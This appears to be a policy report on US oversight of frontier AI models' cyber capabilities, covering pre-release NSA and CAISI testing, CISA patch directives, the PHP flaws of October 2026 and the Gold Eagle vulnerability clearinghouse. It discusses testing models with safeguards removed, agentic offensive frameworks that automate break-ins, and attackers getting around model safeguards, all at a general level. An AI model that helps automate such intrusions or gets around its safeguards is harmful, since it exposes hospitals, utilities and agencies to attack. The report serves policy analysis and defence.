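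In the first case, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the group would have 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Such approval goes further than the order, under which the developer and the government choose partners together.

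OpenAI complied, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It described the arrangement as voluntary but said it did not prefer to release models this way. The restrictions were over by 8 July, and a White House official disputed to Axios that the administration had given a "green light", saying that OpenAI had never needed one.

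The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic of 12 June covered only foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the directive. Commerce ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

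When the White House approached OpenAI, the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, had been off the market for nearly two weeks. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with the same treatment. A threat was probably unnecessary, because a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary programme will consider what officials can do by other means. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the Anthropic episode affects companies' compliance.

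### What different kinds of access reveal

Different kinds of access let a tester learn very different things about a model, but officials speak of "access" without distinguishing between them.

A tester with access through the company's own service sends requests to the company's computers and sees the replies, as a customer would. This is the best way to study the product people will use, including its filters, its refusals and the software around the model. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI to find and fix security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. However, whoever runs the service controls the test conditions. The testers of Kimi K3 could run only some of their cyber evaluations because of how the model was hosted. Access can also end suddenly. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute.

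Running a copy of the model inside a government network removes most of these limits. Testers can use secret tasks without showing them to the company, reproduce the layout of a classified network, and repeat an attempt as often as their hardware allows. If the developer also lets them examine and retrain the model, they can check whether a little extra training brings out skills that did not appear under ordinary questioning. Developers have good reason to hesitate to allow this, since it means handing over the weights, the internal values needed to run the model independently.

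Testers can also ask for a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes this as a frequent practice. When the ordinary version of a model refuses to write an exploit, a tester cannot tell whether it could have written one. Testers can find out by testing a version without safeguards, which also shows what someone would gain by stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. They still need the public version to learn how it will behave.

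Agencies sometimes also want a model so they can test their own defences with it. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to probe the protection of American military networks and to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency learns more about the networks than about the model this way, and the work does not replace a controlled test.

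Under the framework, officials reportedly prefer to test models that are nearly ready for launch, which leaves the developer little time to change anything afterward. Nobody has said publicly whether officials also want a version without safeguards, or whether the agencies will run the models on their own computers.

### How the framework stands

On 4 August, the day after announcing that the framework was complete, the White House went through it with companies at staff-level meetings. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three of them had seen a draft beforehand. Nolan reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, whereas Campus Technology's *White House Intros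 Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the White House announced no agreements. Both can be true if the companies agreed informally.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and no later publication is on record. It is unclear whether anyone has used it. No developer is publicly known to have submitted a model under it, and VandeHei, who reports that the NSA has examined unreleased models, does not connect that work to the framework. The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September is separate and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026).

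People who agree on little else have criticised the decision to withhold the text. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules for AI, as saying in effect that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Londoño (2026) also objected on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute.

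The critics have the stronger argument. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, as Constantin notes, and a description of how to submit a model would be of little help to anyone trying to break into a computer. Officials can publish the framework and revise it later, which would address National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's reason for avoiding fixed rules. He told a conference in August that regulation would be out of date within 48 hours and that the government needs a structure it can adapt. Smaller companies that were not at the meeting have not seen the process, so they cannot prepare for it.

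### The exclusion of open-weight models

The framework applies only to closed models, which stay on computers that the developer controls. It excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Cairncross promoted American open models at the Black Hat security conference on the same day that officials told companies about the exclusion. *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) notes that this raises the question of how the administration will assess the risks of a technology it wants the whole world to use.

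Excluding open-weight models looks backwards on technical grounds. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter or switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models. A preview would not be difficult to arrange, since the developer could give the government and trusted partners access before posting the weights.

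The practical case for excluding open models is stronger. The open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which are unlikely to volunteer their models for NSA testing. A wider framework would mostly have added work for American developers of open models, whom the administration wants to encourage. Government testers can also download an open model once it is released, although that is too late to give defenders a head start.

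Leaving open models out of the framework has probably been a moderate problem so far. In the July tests, the open model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released a month earlier, had reached step 11. If open models keep improving at close to that rate, a framework that covers only closed models will soon miss some of the most capable hacking tools in circulation.

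The effect on American companies is also uncertain. Nolan reports that developers of open models may face fewer obstacles than their closed competitors, but that some fear customers will prefer products that seem to have government approval. Some do not know whether they are allowed to submit a model.

### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

Early access predates the framework. By the time CAISI announced its newest testing agreements in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Meta was also under pressure to join and said in June that it hoped to sign soon, Quartz (2026) reported.

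These agreements allow testing before and after release and support work in classified settings. The centre renegotiated its older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biological and chemical weapons, and to work with the intelligence agencies on methods.

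| | Voluntary framework | CAISI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models that the NSA Director counts as covered | Models that developers agree to provide |
| Dangers tested | Advanced cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after public release |
| Developers publicly known to take part | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
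| Results | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Published in some cases |

CAISI's record is the best evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI's work with British testers led OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete security improvements, which the companies described publicly. NIST is reporting its own success, but the companies' accounts support its claim.

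The older arrangement was not very open either. *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that NIST declined to release the 2024 agreements, with a spokesperson citing "commercial sensitivities". Most of the 40 evaluations were never made public. CAISI was still free to publish, but officials restricted that freedom in June 2026.

### The halt on publication

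Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the executive order. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that Cairncross gave the instruction on national security grounds. The latter is not a strong source, though Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, addressed his protest to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

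In his letter dated 26 June, Budd praises the NSA's expertise and does not object to its role (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argues that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models let American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asks the White House to let CAISI work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible".

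The halt was partial. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes later assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese open-weight models, but none of an American model. Those assessments may also have become narrower. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Department about reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) also asked why officials had blocked reports and removed the documents on CAISI's testing agreements from the web.

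If the pause was meant to give officials time to carry out the order, that reason became much weaker in August, when the benchmark and the framework were due, and a lasting halt needs a better one.

### Secret or public results

The main argument for secrecy is that test results can help attackers. How much they help depends on what the testers publish. A working exploit, or a method for getting past a model's safeguards, would be directly useful to a criminal, and hardly anyone proposes releasing those before the developer has fixed the problem. An overall score is much less useful. NIST disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, which might have encouraged some criminals to download it. But criminals could have learned this by asking the model for an exploit, while a company considering building a product on Kimi K3 might not have thought to check.

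There are good reasons to withhold an unreleased model's test results until it is on sale, and perhaps until the developer has fixed any problems. A foreign intelligence service would learn from a high score which company to steal from, at a time when defenders could not yet use the model themselves. Companies might also stop volunteering models for testing if a poor result could become public before they had a chance to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to describe their weaknesses in 2025 after dealing with them, so delayed publication need not drive developers away.

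However, published results let outsiders catch mistakes, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. It reports that the model failed to achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 7%, and the tasks were independent, it would fail all 41 only about 5% of the time, because 0.93^41 ≈ 0.05. Its true rate on such tasks is therefore probably below 7%, and chance does not explain the gap between it and the most capable models. The results from the simulated network are less conclusive, because chance alone would produce a split of one success in ten against six in ten, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

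Readers also learn that the simulated network had no active defenders, and that the overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber skill rests on a single benchmark. A bank could use this information to decide how worried to be. If the assessment were classified, the bank would have to accept a one-line warning or run its own tests, which a small bank cannot afford.

Publishing results also matters for trust, particularly because the government has been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the developers it tests. If officials ask Anthropic to delay a model and publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was a test result or the quarrel with the Pentagon. Publication would also help officials, since a public score is the easiest way to show that a restriction was justified.

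For models already on sale, the case for publishing scores is much stronger than for hiding them, provided that testers also state the number of attempts and withhold secret tasks and any flaws that attackers could still exploit. NIST already does something close to this in its Kimi K3 assessment, which gives the average scores of leading American models, tested with their safeguards off, without naming them.

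## CISA's directives and defensive services

CISA contributes to AI oversight by helping to secure the systems that a model could be used to attack. This reduces the harm a capable model can do without changing the model or needing its developer's consent. If an agency has already repaired the flaw that a model would exploit, that attack fails, regardless of who built the model or whether its safeguards work. Testing can show officials how well a model hacks, but the result doesn't protect a hospital whose attackers already have a similar model.

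Much of this work depends on speed. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Once they have a working exploit, anyone who hasn't installed the fix is exposed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found Mythos Preview could shorten the attackers' work from weeks to hours. Suppose attackers need 14 days to build an exploit and an agency takes 21 days to install the fix, which leaves it exposed for 7 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the agency is exposed for 20 days, and it would have to install the fix within 8 days to get back to 7 days of exposure.

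### Binding operational directives

CISA can compel action only within the civilian part of the federal government. It issues binding operational directives under powers that Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the most relevant directive, excludes national security systems and certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. State governments and private companies do not have to follow the directives but can use them as guidance.

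CISA can issue an emergency directive for a single urgent threat. MeriTalk reported that a September 2025 directive gave agencies until the end of the next day to patch certain Cisco security devices that a skilled attacker was breaking into. Agencies also had to find all their devices of that kind, collect forensic data from them and disconnect any that Cisco was about to stop supporting.

Most of the routine work depends on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which CISA set up in 2021. Researchers publish far more flaws than any organisation can fix promptly, and attackers use only a small share of them. CISA lists the ones that attackers are using and sets a deadline for agencies to fix each one. Until recently, according to The Record, agencies had three weeks except in rare cases, when CISA shortened the deadline. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA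 Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

CISA officials cited a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix had risen to 43 days. The figures are not limited to federal agencies, but they show that ordinary practice is far too slow if exploits appear within hours.

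### The directive of June 2026

CISA published BOD 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after Trump signed EO 14409. It had already discussed shorter deadlines with several agencies, so the order probably endorsed work well under way. BOD 26-04 replaces the 2021 rules and a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems. Agencies now use four questions to rank each flaw.

| Question | Who answers it | Why it matters |
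|---|---|---|
| Can the public internet reach the vulnerable system? | The agency | An attacker needs no foothold inside the network |
| Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue? | CISA | Somebody is already trying to use it |
| Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit? | CISA | One attacker can hit thousands of targets |
| Does the exploit give total control or only partial control? | CISA | Total control allows theft, sabotage and further attacks |

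If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to deal with it. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) explains that these are calendar days, and that an agency that can't fix the system may disable it or take it off the internet. The agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in, since a patch would not remove them.

Of these questions, AI is most likely to affect the third. An exploit that needs a skilled person at some step today may need no human involvement once a better model comes out, so CISA will have to revisit its answers for old flaws as well as new ones.

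The directive also lets agencies put off less urgent repairs. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The deadlines could be frequent even if only 1% of flaws carry them. A hypothetical agency with 20,000 flaws to deal with in a year would have 200 in the three-day group, or more than one every two days.

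Nobody can yet say how well agencies comply, because they have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new timelines. Meanwhile, CISA has set three-day deadlines for individual flaws. One of the first, in June, was for a flaw in Ivanti Sentry that could let an outsider take full control of some exposed systems. CISA set that deadline two days after Ivanti announced the flaw, according to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*.

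The directive will affect some private companies through their government contracts. It does not bind contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their agreements with those that run or support federal systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. FedRAMP (2026) made matching rules on vulnerabilities compulsory for cloud services by 7 December. Cloud companies that want federal customers therefore have to keep up with CISA's priorities, even though CISA has no power over them.

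### From discovery to deadline: the PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of all websites, were a hard test of the new approach. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password, and the faulty code was over a decade old. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Wiz, who said that AI played a major part in finding the flaws and building working exploits. They said that one researcher using frontier models did in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months.

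The researchers and PHP's developers had planned to announce the flaws together with the fixes, but details leaked early and caused alarm around the world on Tuesday 20 October. The events then ran as follows:

- **21 October.** PHP's developers released the fixes, and CISA published an advisory urging immediate patching. The security firm watchTowr was already seeing attempts to exploit the flaws.
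- **26 October.** On Monday evening CISA added both flaws to its catalogue and gave civilian agencies until Thursday.
- **27 October.** News reports described the first confirmed success by an attacker, which researchers at the AI company Perplexity had caught on decoy servers.
- **29 October.** The deadline for federal agencies arrived.

CISA would not tell reporters what exploitation it had seen. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson pointed to the catalogue's rules, which count failed attempts as active exploitation. By then, companies had recorded thousands of failed attacks, and two security firms had announced successful ones but withdrawn the claim. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) shows that confirmation came at about the time CISA acted. The rule therefore seems sensible, because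 an agency that waited for proof would have started patching when attackers were already getting in.

The three-day deadline gave agencies eight days from the release of the fixes, because it began only when CISA listed the flaws. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws from the first of those eight days. If AI keeps shortening the time needed to build an exploit, CISA may gain more by listing flaws sooner than by cutting the deadline to two days. But many alarming flaws are never exploited, and a catalogue that included all of them would no longer help agencies decide what to fix first.

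Greig found it unclear how many federal systems use PHP, so it is hard to judge how much the order achieved. The company Censys counted 42 million PHP services on the internet, just over 10 million of which had received the fix by 27 October. Experts feared that millions of sites run versions too old to update. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline.

### Scanning, monitoring and incident response

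An agency can patch only the systems it knows about. CISA's Cyber Hygiene service scans an organisation's internet-facing systems from outside and reports known weaknesses. Under BOD 26-04, civilian agencies must keep giving the scanners access and must confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names they expose (CISA, 2026). This requirement is probably one of the more useful ones, because automated attackers can easily find servers that agencies have forgotten. CISA also runs the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which gives agencies tools to list the devices and software inside their networks and report on their condition.

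CISA helps respond to successful cyberattacks, including some that AI agents now partly carry out. On 30 November 2026 it published an alert on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use language models to automate stages of a break-in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five of them, including ARTEX and HexStrike. By then, the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such programs at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators.

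According to the alert, the attackers use the same methods and exploit the same flaws as before, but they work faster and reach more targets. The standard defences therefore still work, and CISA recommends familiar measures such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and using login methods that resist phishing. It also suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped running.

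Its advice on preparation responds more directly to the attackers' speed. CISA wants organisations to decide in advance who may cut off a compromised system and to rehearse doing it, because an employee who has to find a manager before unplugging a server will be too slow to stop an automated attack. A day later, the FBI released its own six-step approach, Countershift, which is also meant to get intrusions reported faster (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

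This casework could be valuable to those who oversee the models, because incident responders can see what criminals manage to do with a model in practice, which a laboratory benchmark does not measure. However, the alert does not give the number of incidents or name the language models used in them. If CISA recorded which models attackers used, and whether they had got around a company's safeguards or had downloaded a model without any, officials could check whether the framework covers the right models. CISA could publish totals from these records without identifying victims.

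### Cooperation with AI companies

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a voluntary partnership that CISA founded in 2021, brings companies and government agencies together to plan for attacks and share warnings. Its AI work began in 2024 with exercises in which AI developers and officials rehearsed responding to an attack involving an AI system. In January 2025 CISA published the collaborative's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains what a company can report about an incident or a weakness and what CISA will do with the report.

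CISA and AI developers can help each other. A developer that notices a customer using its model to break into water utilities can warn CISA, which can alert the utilities. If CISA's responders find an attacker's program sending requests to a commercial model, they can tell the developer, which can close the account. Sharing warnings doesn't help when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because there is no account to close.

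### CISA's access to Mythos Preview

CISA also needed its own access to a frontier model, because conventional scanners mostly look for known flaws. It got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June 2026, about two months after the model was announced and later than the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre.

According to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026), officials had discussed making CISA the hub for using Mythos to scan agencies' networks, especially for weaknesses that outsiders could reach. By then, agencies' technology chiefs were asking companies about Mythos because the National Cyber Director's office had told them little about it. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that nothing is "a magic wand" for fixing vulnerabilities and that using AI would involve "a training curve".

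By July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests other agencies' defences, was running Mythos on the government's code repositories, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew on a Reuters report. With access to the code, a model can look for previously unknown flaws, including ones that an outside scan would miss. Sources said Mythos had already found a large number of them, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*.

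These reports all rely on three unnamed people, and Paganini (2026) notes in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* that neither CISA nor Anthropic commented. "A large number" could mean dozens of serious flaws or thousands of trivial ones. It is also unclear whose code CISA is scanning. Bronwen Aker of Black Hills Information Security, a security firm, argued in CPO Magazine that the public should know whether government staff or outside suppliers wrote it. An agency can repair its own program, but if the flaw is in a commercial product, the supplier has to write the fix and every other customer is exposed too. The new clearinghouse has a role in such cases.

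### Hospitals, community banks and local utilities

CISA's deadline under EO 14409 to widen access to AI-based defensive tools passed in early July. No publicly known CISA programme gives hospitals, community banks or local utilities their own access to a model like Mythos. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview mainly with very large companies, and has since added partners in industry and abroad.

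Small operators certainly get free scanning and advice from CISA. Industry groups help spread the advice. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape*, for example, alerted water utilities to the June directive. For a small operator, the most useful part of that directive may be the permission to ignore less urgent updates. CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions for every catalogued flaw in the public numbering system, so a technician at a rural hospital can see which of this month's hundred updates need attention today and leave most of the rest.

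Direct access to a frontier model would probably help these organisations less than it seems. A community bank buys nearly all its software, so if the model found a flaw, the bank would have to wait for the supplier to fix it. Giving the model to the few companies that supply thousands of small banks and hospitals would be more efficient, because they can fix a product once for all their customers. The case for direct access is stronger when the model checks how a particular network is set up, since that differs between organisations and no supplier can fix it remotely.

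CISA's plans suggest that it will prioritise the most important operators. In a memo of 2 November, Andersen told senior staff to concentrate on risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. On that view, a small water company may deserve help before a bigger one if a hospital or a power plant relies on it. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and cannot visit every operator. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that a strategy published in October includes a yearlong review of CISA's services.

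Each of these tools depends on a recipient who can use it. A federal agency facing a three-day deadline can disconnect a website, but a hospital can't easily disconnect its patient records system, and a utility may have to shut down a pump to update its controls. Installing a fix also takes someone who knows where the software is and what might break. A town with one part-time technician can receive an alert at the same time as a large bank and still need weeks to act on it.

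## The clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

Most organisations depend on others to repair their software, so somebody has to tell the people who maintain the code about each flaw a model finds. The clearinghouse that EO 14409 assigned to the Treasury is meant to coordinate this work. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the order's deadline.

Officials created the clearinghouse because AI models were finding flaws faster than people could deal with them. Much of the software in banks and power plants contains open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, and much of that code is maintained by volunteers. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that these developers said they were overwhelmed by AI-generated reports, some of them startlingly accurate. Commercial suppliers have the same trouble. At a June panel of the Congressional Internet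 Caucus Academy, a speaker described an unnamed company that had needed about 50 urgent patches two years earlier and now needed 40 a day.

Duplication makes this worse. People who use similar models to check the same popular program will often find the same flaw, so the maintainer may get ten reports of it while nobody checks a less popular program.

### Who runs Gold Eagle

The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Department of War, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) notes that the Treasury's lead makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

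CISA provides most of the clearinghouse's infrastructure. It already had a programme for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately and both wait for a patch before going public. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* directs people to the VINCE platform, which CISA sponsors and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts. Anyone can submit a report there, even anonymously, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center handle the cases.

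The NSA's role is much less clear. The order requires the Treasury to consult the agency, and the White House (2026) launch statement mentions the Department of War without giving the NSA a task. The NSA's clearest public contribution to disclosure is CISA's guide *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the NSA co-wrote, as did Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. The NSA could probably help more by telling the clearinghouse which kinds of software foreign hackers are trying to break into.

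Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a vulnerability. Anthropic has said it will take part. The government has not named the other companies, though National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

### From discovery to patch

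Suppose a model finds a flaw in an open-source component that reads medical images. The flaw would let an attacker use a specially made image to run commands on the computer that opens it.

First, someone has to confirm the flaw is real, usually by triggering it on a clean copy of the software. Anthropic has people review its models' findings before it contacts a maintainer, according to the security company SecPod. Confirmation used to be the main worry because early models produced many false reports. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that this concern is "probably a bit outdated" now that organisations have learned to use Mythos and similar models well.

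The finder can then write directly to the maintainer, as most finders probably will, or report the flaw to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle's software screens the report and looks for duplicates. If the report meets CISA's standards, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, adds that people with traditional reports should keep using VINCE directly.

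Removing duplicates is hard because two reports may describe different crashes with a single cause, or similar crashes with two causes. If the software merges reports of two different flaws, the maintainer fixes only one of them. Analysts also have to check whether a reported flaw is new. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) reports that analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, which supports CISA's disclosure work, search old cases and the public list of numbered flaws, known as CVEs, before opening a case.

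The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI will rank the reports and pass them to the CERT Coordination Center. The first serious delay is likely at the center. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, says it cannot afford enough analysts, and reports could wait there for weeks or months.

The maintainer of the image component then has to understand the flaw, write a patch and make sure it does not break anything. For a volunteer with a day job, this can easily take a month. Finders put pressure on maintainers by setting a date on which they will publish, usually 90 days after the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, will cut its own limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).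 A shorter limit makes sense when attackers with a good model may find the same flaw independently. It also means some maintainers will miss the date, and the flaw will become public before it has a patch.

A patch for the component protects the hospital only after the scanner's maker has added the new code to its own product and tested it, and the hospital has installed the update. The security firm Mandiant calculated in March that attackers started exploiting flaws an average of seven days before patches were available.

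Operators also need to know that an update matters. Many scanning tools recognise missing patches by their CVE numbers, but the system that issues the numbers is under strain. Cybersecurity Dive reported that MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the system, almost lost its federal funding in 2025. In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on rebuilding the national database that adds details to each number, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

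More people learn about the flaw at every stage, and any of them could leak it or use it.

| Stage | People who may know about the flaw |
|---|---|
| A model finds it | The finder, and possibly the company that runs the model |
| Gold Eagle receives the report | Staff at the Software Engineering Institute and CISA, and perhaps at other agencies |
| The maintainer learns of it | The maintainer's team, and often the makers of products that contain the code |
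| The patch comes out | Everyone, including attackers who compare the old code with the new |

The day after the launch, the administration had still not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A senior official told The Record that staff were building a system to share information about flaws without leaks. Preventing leaks is difficult even in a small group, as the early leak of the PHP flaws in October showed.

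Anthropic publishes hashes of some of its reports on flaws it has discovered. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the text, which does not reveal the flaw. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same text when it published the hash. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* describes this as a way to check claims about "thousands" of secret flaws. Outsiders still cannot judge how serious a flaw is until Anthropic releases the report.

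### How many flaws, and how many fixes

Researchers recorded 48,171 vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and forecasts for 2026 ranged from 50,000 to 70,000. The 2026 count had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI.

Many of the flaws were years old and nobody had noticed them, so the rise does not mean that software got worse in 2026. The share that attackers exploit has also stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, they would exploit about 670 of 48,171 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000, so defenders would have about twice as many emergencies to deal with. The flaws may also be getting more serious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that flaws discovered by AI are more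 likely than others to let an attacker run commands remotely.

Fixes have not kept pace with discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had marked as fixed and another 4,866 that it had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these 5,083 reports had led to a recorded fix.

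A rough calculation shows what this means for the backlog. Assume that the reports and fixes were spread evenly over the seven months from April to November:

- reports: 5,083 ÷ 7 ≈ 726 a month
- fixes: 217 ÷ 7 = 31 a month
- growth of the backlog: 726 − 31 = 695 a month

If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers working at that speed would need 4,866 ÷ 31 ≈ 157 months, or about 13 years, to clear the list. This forecast is certainly too pessimistic, because some of the reports were only weeks old, a maintainer may fix a flaw long before anyone updates the ledger, and maintainers can use AI to write patches too. But even if the true rate of fixing were ten times higher, the backlog would still have been growing by more than 400 flaws a month.

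Ranking flaws can help far more than fixing them faster. If attackers would ever exploit only 1.4% of the 4,866 flaws, about 68 are urgent, and maintainers could fix those in a little over two months even at the slow rate. Nobody knows in advance which 68, and the share may well be higher for the kind of flaw Anthropic reports. But if a clearinghouse could pick out a tenth of the list that contained nearly all the dangerous flaws, maintainers would finish that tenth in 16 months, compared with 13 years for the whole list. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) also favoured ranking flaws by how exposed and exploitable they are, much as CISA's June directive does.

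### The NSA's use of undisclosed flaws

The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, partly by using flaws unknown to the software's makers, called zero-days. Once the maker releases a patch, the NSA can no longer use that flaw to get into machines that install it. So the NSA, which advises on a clearinghouse for undisclosed flaws, has a reason to want some of them left unpatched.

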